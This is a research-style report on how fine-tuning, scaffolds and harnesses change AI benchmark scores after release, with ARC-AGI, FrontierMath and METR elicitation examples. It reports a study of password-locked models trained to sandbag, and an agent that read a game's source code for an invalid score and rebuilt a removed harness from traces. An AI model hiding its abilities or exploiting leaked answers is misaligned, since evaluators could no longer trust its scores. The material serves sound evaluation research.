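Guidance from a teacher can help a model learn from hard problems that it rarely or never solves alone. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, adds a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, since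 the new solutions came partly from the teacher.

### Skills that a test can miss

Fine-tuning can reveal skills that ordinary prompts do not. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance without the password. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on demonstrations in one subject often restored performance in others, even when those had different passwords.

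Training on poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden skill, however many there were. Reinforcement learning often worked without any demonstrations, but it did badly on competition mathematics when the visible behaviour was so weak that the model rarely found a correct solution. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden skills may be harder to recover than these artificial ones. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

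A model may also score badly because it has had little practice with a type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, a study first published in 2024, compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. They fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

C is the compute used in the original training, c is the point at which models start to beat random guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

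Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on each test, mainly because the older models improved much more. When only the older models were fine-tuned, they gained about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' original lead. The newer models had probably seen more test-like material in their original training. An older model can therefore catch up on a particular kind of task with light fine-tuning, though this doesn't make it equal to a newer model at everything.

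A model already trained extensively may gain less from further fine-tuning. In August 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used the company's own reinforcement learning tools to raise the model's scores in biology and cybersecurity as far as they could. They assumed an adversary with millions of dollars to spend on computing, so this was a much larger effort than s1.

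The model's scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer and partly because its abilities improved. It remained below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests and was about level with o3 on a set of outside tests. In cybersecurity, the gain was within the margin of error. Imitating successful runs and selecting among several proposed actions added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level security challenges at least once.

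Most of the remaining cybersecurity failures came from poor time management, misused tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more training on security tasks added little, because the model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. They also used simple scaffolds and fairly small datasets, and think better scaffolds could raise the scores. OpenAI was assessing its own release, so an outside replication would make the result more convincing.

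### Training the weights and the harness together

A harness that suits a model before fine-tuning may not suit it afterwards. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *JoMoHa* with two Qwen models of about 9 billion parameters each. The Engineer writes the harness code, and the Solver uses the harness to carry out tasks. When they trained the two models in long alternating phases, success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%.

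To find out why, they tested two versions of the Solver with the same saved harness and without it.

| Solver | Without the saved harness | With the saved harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 points |
| Later version | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 points |

The Solver had become much worse, and the unchanged harness had become more harmful to it. In one task, the agent had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The harness looked for the agent's last action in the wrong place, so it did not register that the sponge was clean and kept directing the agent to clean it again. The later Solver finished this task in 14 turns without the harness, but used all 50 of its turns without finishing when the harness was on.

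JoMoHa trains both models from the same attempts. The Engineer writes a harness, the Solver attempts a task with it, and both receive the same reward for success. Four additions keep the two in step:

- Each model's estimate of its expected reward takes the conditions of the collaboration into account.
- The training program scales these estimates separately for the two models.
- An attempt gets less weight if the other model has since become less likely to act as it did then.
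- The Solver receives three updates for every two that the Engineer receives.

| Training method | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Harness only | 80.5% |
| Both, without the four additions | 88.5% |
| Weights only | 89.5% |
| Solver trained, Engineer frozen but still writing harnesses | 90.5% |
| JoMoHa | 97.0% |

Joint training alone did no better than training only the weights, so the additions were necessary. Most of the final performance came from the Solver's weights. In a separate comparison, the final Solver scored 91.5% without a learned harness and 96.5% with the final one.

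The advantage was smaller on WebShop, an online shopping simulation, where JoMoHa reached 45.8%, and on DBBench, a set of database tasks, where it reached 68.0%. Both scores were about 2 points above the best competing result. Wu and colleagues took most of the competing scores from another paper instead of running those methods. They call their method recursive self-improvement, although the training procedure stayed fixed. They also didn't measure how many tasks the model could solve at least once in many attempts, so the gains could reflect more reliable success on tasks it could already solve, success on new tasks, or both.

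### Who can fine-tune a model

Anyone who can download a model's weights can use all of these procedures on any data, and the developer can't recall the copies. The procedures can also run on modest hardware. Pourcel and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on a single H100 chip using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether LoRA can teach a model to correct its own mistakes. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* cites one comparison in which LoRA did almost as well as training all the weights and another in which it failed, though the second used only a very small model.

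OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that safety tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly change it, including fine-tuning. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests by Wallace and colleagues and concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

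With a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the data while the developer keeps the weights and runs the training. This lets the developer limit the available methods, screen the data and withdraw the resulting model. A service that accepts only examples of good answers could support training like that in s1, but not JoMoHa, which needs control over the whole training process. If the developer offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can change only the prompts, tools and scaffold.

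Someone with access to a model's weights also needs good training data or a reliable verifier. Assembling some of Wallace and colleagues' biology datasets probably required more expertise than a novice would have. A closed model can supply some of the missing data. For example, s1 was trained on answers written by Gemini. The developer of a closed model can fine-tune it at any time, so outsiders who see its score rise may not know whether the weights have changed.

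## Released models scored again with new scaffolds

The experiments described so far mostly run old and new scaffolds on the same tasks. Public scores are harder to compare. A model gets an official score at release, and a few weeks later an outside team announces a much higher score for the same model using the team's own scaffold.

Many of these cases involve ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Each benchmark has a public set of tasks that anyone can download. ARC Prize tests leading models on a semi-private set, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies that run the models. It keeps a fully private set for its competition. ARC Prize warns that outsiders' scores often can't be compared with its own, because the tasks, prompts and many other details may differ.

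### Refinement loops on grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of coloured-grid puzzle as ARC-AGI-1, but with more complex rules. Much of the progress in 2025 came from refinement loops, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, define as loops that improve a program step by step, guided by a feedback signal. A typical loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a program that should turn each example's input grid into its output grid.
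2. The scaffold runs the program on the examples and compares the results with the correct grids.
3. The model sees where they differ and revises the program.
4. The cycle repeats until the program reproduces every example or the budget runs out. The scaffold then runs the program on the test grid.

The examples serve as the verifier, but a wrong program can pass them. If the shape in every example moves three squares to the right, a program that always moves it three squares to the right will pass, even if the true rule is to move the shape until it hits a wall.

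Poetiq, an AI start-up, built a loop of this kind. The loop has the model write code for each puzzle, runs and corrects the code, and combines several independent runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize (2025) verified the loop with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle alone and 54% at $31 per puzzle with the loop.

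On the 120 semi-private puzzles, that is about 28 more solved, at 38 times the cost. The cost per solved puzzle rose from about $2.60 to $57. ARC Prize describes such gains as better reliability, but it normally runs each set-up only once, which isn't enough to tell whether the model is more consistent on puzzles it could already sometimes solve or can now solve puzzles it couldn't before.

Poetiq reported a similar result for Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle, whereas the model alone had scored 37.6% at $2.20. In December 2025, Poetiq also claimed 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for less than $8 per puzzle, but on the public set and after changes to the prompt and code.

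*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generates candidate answers separately from text, images and code, then has a judge model compare them by reading all their reasoning in a single prompt. The judge can choose the correct answer even when most candidates are wrong, which a majority vote can't do. The system scored 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 per puzzle. Land found that repeated refinement made the candidates more alike and lowered the score, so Poetiq's method is not the only way to gain from extra attempts.

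Land compared the system with the best standalone models, not with its own components, so the result doesn't show how much any single named model gained. Land's baseline of 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro alone also looks wrong, because it matches ARC Prize's figure for Gemini 3 Pro inside Poetiq's loop.

Later models soon outscored both systems. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the same semi-private set without an outside scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

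The largest relative gain dates from June 2024, when Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on the password-locked models, had GPT-4o write and refine thousands of programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports scores of 43% for his system on semi-private puzzles and 5% for GPT-4o alone. The survey of agent systems cited earlier reported that GPT-4o's scores on SWE-bench Verified also varied widely with the scaffold.

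### Claude Opus 5 on public and hidden games

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the agent has to discover. Its score, relative human action efficiency, depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games.

On July 24, 2026, ARC Prize reported that Opus 5 had scored 30.16% on the semi-private games, the highest score at the time. ARC Prize had time to test the model only at High reasoning effort. Within weeks, several teams announced scores of about 100% with Opus 5 in their own harnesses.

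NVIDIA reported 100% with AVO, an agent system that keeps a memory of earlier attempts and has a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it stops making progress. FullStack's *NVIDIA's AVO* dates the announcement to August 21. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler set-up, in which the harness logs each game's history to a file. Opus 5 searches the log, writes scripts to test its ideas and saves its next moves to another file. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

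NVIDIA's result comes from the 25 public games, and the Strands result appears to as well, judging by the number of games. Neither can be compared directly with the 30.16% score, which comes from a different task set. Strands makes that comparison anyway, without mentioning the difference. NVIDIA says in its subtitle that AVO raised Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but warns in the text that the gap does not measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and evaluation set-up also differed.

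It's not clear which set is easier. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, ARC Prize called the public games "materially easier" than the private ones, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games in the official harness, which fits the paper's description, but that is only one model's result.

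The public games provide a fairer baseline. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 alone completed five that no model had beaten before, bringing the total completed by any model to six. Opus 5 therefore completed five or six of the 25 games in the official harness, while AVO completed all 25. The size of the gain is uncertain, but it was clearly large on these games.

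Some of the perfect scores also measure something other than an agent's first attempt at a game. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) gives an unusually open account of one such system. The agent writes a program to predict how the game will respond, checks the program against everything seen so far, and uses it to plan. Once the agent has a solution, it writes down the moves for each level, and the harness replays them without the model. The 100% score is for this final replay. ARC Prize's own tests also count the exploratory moves, and they stop an agent that uses more than five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline.

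Before these results appeared, ARC Prize wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that agents could in principle reach 100% on the public set and that it would never put public scores on the official leaderboard. Its separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts public scores as self-reported. That list includes Tycho, another system that ran on Opus 5 and reached 100% on the public games five days after the model's launch.

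### Memory settings and GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI published a re-scoring of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of that low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model eventually could no longer see its early moves.

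OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. The model also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first in the official harness.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of the criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The article's headline comparison has the same flaw as the Strands one, because it compares OpenAI's 38.3% on public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on semi-private ones.

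ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs (to the nearest $1,000) for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
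|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, were published on the same day, so they don't show improvement over time. They also come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the difference ranges from 36 points at Max to about 80 at Low. Unlike Poetiq's loop, the better harness was cheaper, partly because Astra did not have to repeat its reasoning.

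This is stronger evidence for the effect of a harness than any of the Opus 5 claims, because the same tester ran the same model on the same hidden games. It is weak evidence of what outsiders can add, though, because OpenAI designed the features that made the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news stories, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

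### A blind test in mathematics

Google's AI co-mathematician, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, is an example outside puzzles and games. It tries several approaches in parallel, can use tools and must put its work through rounds of review. Epoch AI tested it on Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark.

According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. A difference of about 14 problems is unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the test, so they could not have tuned the scaffold to those problems as they went along.

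The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved and missed two that others had. This suggests that it can solve some problems earlier systems couldn't, though with only one run per problem, the difference could be luck. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold's design from the effects of the extra computation and the tools.

### The cases side by side

Intervals in the table run from the model's launch to the later result unless otherwise noted. Cost per game is the reported total divided by 25.

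| Model and benchmark | First score | Later score | Interval | Cost per task | Task set | Who checked the later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43%, Greenblatt, June 2024 | 35 days | $40,000 in total for the later score | Semi-private both times | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54%, Poetiq, December 2025 | Two to three weeks | $0.81, then $31 | Semi-private both times | ARC Prize |
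| Gemini 3.1 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% | 48%, AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | More than a month | Not reported | Tier 4 both times; 48 problems in the later test | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | 13.3% | 38.3%, OpenAI's settings, July 2026 | Published together | Not reported | Public both times | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% | 100%, Tycho, July 2026 | 5 days | $119 for the later score | Semi-private, then public | Self-reported |
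| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% | 100%, AVO, August 2026 | 28 days | Not reported | Semi-private, then public | NVIDIA, using the official scorecard |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% | 99.95%, Strands, September 2026 or later | At least 41 days | Not reported | Semi-private, then apparently public | Self-reported |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% | 100%, Kepler, September 2026 | 68 days, to the revised report | $31 for the later score | Semi-private, then public | Wu; the benchmark's server replayed the moves |

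The first three rows are the most convincing, because someone other than the scaffold's developer checked the later score on tasks that were not public. There, the scaffold added 23 to 38 points. The intervals depend more on when people tried than on how long a scaffold takes to develop. Tycho's interval was only five days because its developers could plug a new model into a method that others had already explored.

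### Missing failures, leaks and tuning

Few people announce that their scaffold made no difference, so a table of successes can't show how often scaffolds help. Selective publication can also exaggerate gains. If 20 teams each tried a useless scaffold with Gemini 3 Pro on the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and only the luckiest team published, its score would be about 8 points too high on average, assuming the puzzles were equally hard. Such luck can't explain Poetiq's 23-point gain, but it could produce many smaller ones.

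Some weak results are public. ARC Prize's community list for ARC-AGI-3 has 14 entries, with scores from 5.2% to 100%. Higher spending did not reliably come with higher scores. DreamTeam cost $18,000 and scored 38.1%, while baseline1, a coding agent, scored 99.0% for $400. However, the entries use different models, and teams choose whether to submit.

Tuning to the test is harder to rule out, because Wu developed and tested Kepler on the same 25 games over 330 runs. Wu warns that the results don't show how well it would do on new games. The first version already scored 97.78%, so Wu's own tuning added only about two points overall, and one later version fell to 94.01%. But Wu started from a method that other teams had tried on those games.

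Knowledge of a public game can also pass from one model to another. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after reading manuals written by GPT-5.6. That may be a good test of learning from instructions, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar game.

Agents sometimes find answers they weren't meant to see. One of Wu's runs earned an invalid perfect score because the agent could read the game's source code. Wu removed the harness for a control test, but the agents found enough traces of it on the computer to rebuild it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in earlier harnesses and the steps taken to fix them. Without such safeguards, a team could attribute a higher score to a better scaffold when it came from leaked information.

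Public tasks may also enter a model's training data. When ARC Prize checked its 2024 results on hidden puzzles, the program that had won the 2020 competition dropped from 39% on public puzzles to 17%, and Claude 3.5 dropped from 21% to 14%. Greenblatt's system scored about the same on both, with 42% on public puzzles and 43% on semi-private ones. Land's system dropped from 76.1% to 72.9%.

Keeping test puzzles hidden helps less if they closely resemble the public ones. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize saw it use the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained many ARC puzzles. Training on them could raise the score with and without a scaffold, by an unknown amount.

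Other gains can't be attributed to a single model because the system combines several. Some of the systems Poetiq announced in November 2025, for example, combined Gemini 3 with GPT-5.1. A combined system can do better because one model solves tasks that the other can't, even if the scaffold improves neither model.

### Whether the scaffolds work on other tasks

Poetiq acknowledges that its ARC-AGI solver is specialised, but says the larger system behind it is meant for general use. The solver's loop carried over from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Carrying it over to a different kind of task is harder, as there may be no example pairs to check a program against.

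Success on the public ARC-AGI-3 games may not carry over to the hidden ones. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one early prize winner in its 2026 competition found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard. This entrant's best run had all the extra components switched off.

AVO has the strongest claim to be general. NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs for graphics chips. In seven days, it explored more than 500 ideas and produced code up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the agent and changed the tools and interface. But the new interface borrowed from VISTA, a system built for the same games, and NVIDIA did not test Opus 5 with that interface and a simpler agent. The Strands harness also combines general software with PRO-LONG, a method whose developers had worked with ARC Prize on testing the benchmark.

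*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) moved a harness from two Pokémon games to ARC-AGI-3 with three modifications. The harness lets the agent save useful routines as skills and rewrite its own instructions during play. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it scored 20.54% on the public games and cost $774. Hermes, another general agent running on the same model, scored 8.25% and cost $5,674. Hermes completed more levels (70 compared with 64), but it used about 15 times as many actions as people did on the levels it completed, compared with about 1.5 times for Continual Harness.

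A general harness can also do badly. When ARC Prize adapted the popular agent OpenClaw for the games and gave it memory and code execution, it scored 5.2% with Claude Opus 4.7.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested how much the specialised parts contribute. All four versions of his agent used OpenAI's Codex, with files, a command line and Python. The simplest version only had to describe the game in words, while the fullest had to write a working simulation, simplify it and check it against every recorded observation. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the fullest version always came first, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. Using a better model or a higher reasoning effort often made more difference than changing the version.

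With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the simplest version completed every public level and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A general coding agent may therefore need nothing puzzle-specific to get a near-perfect result. Rodionov cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games and that he did not test on hidden games.

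## What a launch-time score does and does not tell a reader

A launch-time score estimates how often one version of a model succeeds on a fixed set of tasks with a particular scaffold, set of tools, token budget and number of attempts. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the weights stay the same. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in one harness and 98.6% in another, at the same reasoning effort. Each figure estimates Astra's performance only for people who will use it in a similar way on similar tasks.

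Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound, because later enhancements may raise it. Their advice assumes that the successes are genuine, but a score can be too high if the agent found leaked answers or the model had memorised the tasks. METR (2024), in its guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities, advises testers to look for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long passages copied from a known solution, before they discard a high score.

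### One success in 20 attempts

The imagined agent from the start of this report succeeded once in 20 attempts on launch day. Its measured success rate is 5%, but 20 attempts are too few to fix the true rate with any precision. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. At the lower end, an agent would get one or more successes in 20 attempts only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, it would get one or none only 2.5% of the time:

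lower end: 1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.13%

upper end: (1 − p)^20 + 20 · p · (1 − p)^19 = 0.025, so p ≈ 24.9%

These two rates have very different practical consequences. The table assumes independent attempts and a perfect verifier.

| True success rate | Average attempts per success | Chance of a success within 10 attempts | Chance of a success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | About 790 | 1% | 6% |
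| 5% | 20 | 40% | 92% |
| 24.9% | 4 | 94% | Almost 100% |

An agent that fails all 20 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 17%. More attempts narrow the range. With 10 successes in 200 attempts, the measured rate is 5% and the interval runs from 2.4% to 9%.

The interval covers only chance variation within the same set-up. In the example, a better scaffold later raised the result to 15 successes in 20, with an interval from 51% to 91%. Repeating the original test thousands of times on launch day would have measured the old scaffold's success rate very precisely, but it would not have predicted this improvement. A smaller rise, from one success in 20 to four, could easily be luck.

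METR (2024) accounts for this uncertainty in an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. If a safety decision depends on the score being below a threshold, the tester must repeat all the tasks until the whole 95% interval is below that threshold, or else treat the model as above it. For example, if the threshold is a 10% success rate on one task, a measured rate of 5% would clear the model after 200 runs, but not after 20 or 100. The tester also has to correct for stopping early, because each check between rounds is another chance for the interval to fall below the threshold by luck. METR found large differences between repeated runs even when it set the model to always pick its most likely token.

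Whether a 5% success rate is worrying depends on how many successes someone needs. METR's tasks are mostly routine ones that an agent would have to do reliably to gather resources and resist being shut down. For plans that require many such tasks in a row, most of the danger comes from making rare successes reliable. An agent that succeeds at each task 10% of the time has practically no chance of completing 24 in a row, but if a better scaffold raises that rate to 95%, it completes all 24 about 29% of the time.

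For a task such as building a biological weapon, one success among many attempts could be enough. METR's test set mostly leaves out such tasks. For these, METR suggests, among other options, giving the agent about ten times the resources and letting it divide them between parallel attempts, retries and one long attempt. METR advises against a threshold based on whether the model ever succeeds, because the result would depend too much on chance and a developer could rerun the test until it got the result it wanted.

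### Budgets, verifiers and open weights

A score at a single token budget doesn't show whether the agent had nothing useful left to do or just ran out of tokens. A second score at half the budget would help a great deal, and testers can often get one without extra runs. In its 2024 experiment with GPT-4, METR calculated the success rate at smaller budgets from the same runs. This was possible because the agents had no information about their limit and so couldn't adjust their work to fit it.

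In its protocol, METR asks for a budget of at least twice what the human labour for a task would cost, and explains that agents seldom made good use of much more. That was a fair description of agents in early 2024, but McFadyen and colleagues have since found newer models still improving at 10 million tokens on some benchmarks. The curve of score against budget therefore has to be measured for the model and kind of task in question.

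Rare successes are of little use to users who have no verifier to identify them. For these users, the single-attempt score is the relevant one, and a published score is too optimistic if it counts a task as solved when any of several attempts succeeded.

A launch-time score covers only the version the developer released, and if the weights are open, anyone can fine-tune the model. METR adds that closed weights don't rule this out, since thieves could steal them and employees could modify the model. Even if the weights are secure, many users of a widely available model will try different prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they might achieve.

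### How hard the testers tried

METR's guidelines describe a reasonable effort at elicitation. Testers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available. They then run it on practice tasks, read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds, which they treat differently in the final test.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
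|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the task instructions, or the agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left | Fix the problem and rerun, correct it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: nobody knows an obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then leave any remaining failures |
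| Trade-off: a fix for this task may do harm on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or improve it on the practice tasks and leave the rest |

Testers may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and the five most important other causes of failure, even if new kinds keep appearing. The final score may therefore be higher than the share of runs that succeeded. This is deliberate, because METR wants to estimate what a moderate amount of further work would achieve without making testers do all of it first.

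Several cases from earlier sections fit these categories. Dettmers's models misspelled the names of their tools, a spurious failure that any competent team would fix. Claude Opus 4.5 found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway, and GPT-5 ended unattended runs by offering more help. METR would also count both of these as spurious. The HotpotQA scaffold that searched for the wrong words is harder to classify because the fix was simple, but someone had to notice that the scaffold was at fault and not the model.

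METR also lists warning signs of a bad test. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task suggest a crash, an ambiguous instruction or a lucky guess. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the score falls after the testers remove or repeat some runs, they may be gaming the evaluation, since correcting spurious failures should only raise the score. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final ones suggests the testers tuned the scaffold too closely to the practice set. METR recommends checking the whole procedure on an older model with a known level of ability, or on a password-locked model like those Greenblatt and colleagues trained.

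At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. If a team at an AI developer tries for a month and can't achieve much more, METR considers that moderately good evidence for this. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents may later make improvements easy that were hard at the time of the test. The harness searches of 2026 are an example of the second problem, since a tester in 2024 couldn't have used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite the scaffold.

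When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with them or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Readers can still use them as a checklist, because without a description of the scaffold, the budget and the reasons for failure, they can't tell whether a score reflects the limits of the model or of the testing.

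### Why gains from separate studies do not multiply

Multiplying gains measured separately may not accurately predict the score when both changes are used together. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks on its own, 60 with a browser, and 60 with a self-check instead. Each change multiplies the score by 1.5, so multiplying the two gains predicts 90 solved tasks with both.

If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, and two separate studies each find that a different change raises that to 60, the effect of combining the changes depends on which tasks they add. The agent with both changes still solves only 60 if they add the same 20 tasks, and 80 if they add entirely different ones. It could reach 90, the result of compounding the two 50% gains, only if the combination also solved ten tasks that neither change solved alone. That can happen when a task requires both a fact from the web and a check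 on how the agent used it, but measuring it requires testing the changes together. A gain measured from one starting point also doesn't apply to another, since a 50% gain for an agent that already solves 80 tasks would mean solving 120 out of 100.

To measure how much the gains from two post-release changes overlap, researchers can run the same model on the same tasks with neither change, with each one alone and with both. Few studies do this, so Lifland and colleagues had to guess the overlap for their forecast.

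*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, illustrates how quickly several factors multiplied together can change a score. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine downgrades, including no reasoning, a lower-tier model, a weaker scaffold and no tools. Multiplying the nine factors leaves about 12% of the original score, or 9.9%. Even if each downgrade only multiplied the score by 0.9, all nine together would leave 39% of it.

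Gringras and Salahshoor present this result as an illustration and warn that real settings interact and can compensate for one another. The scaffold factor, 0.53, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the drop comes from the model. Only three of the nine factors come from measurements on that benchmark, and they estimated the other six from the nearest public comparisons. The result therefore does not predict what Opus 4.6 would score in a poor set-up.

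### Old models in published research

The main finding of *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, is about a different gap, between the models that academics test and the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large database of academic work and found 112,303 candidate papers, mostly from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model to select 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law and education. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the strongest model in the paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test.

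They measured the gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap widened by about four points a year.

The figure depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap is 14.84 points if they assume no delay and 3.83 if they assume a year. In the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with a known index value, the median gap is 3.52 points, but these papers aren't a random sample, since medical papers give a date far more often than coding papers. The evidence that academic tests lag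 behind is strong, but a typical lag of more than ten points is much less certain.

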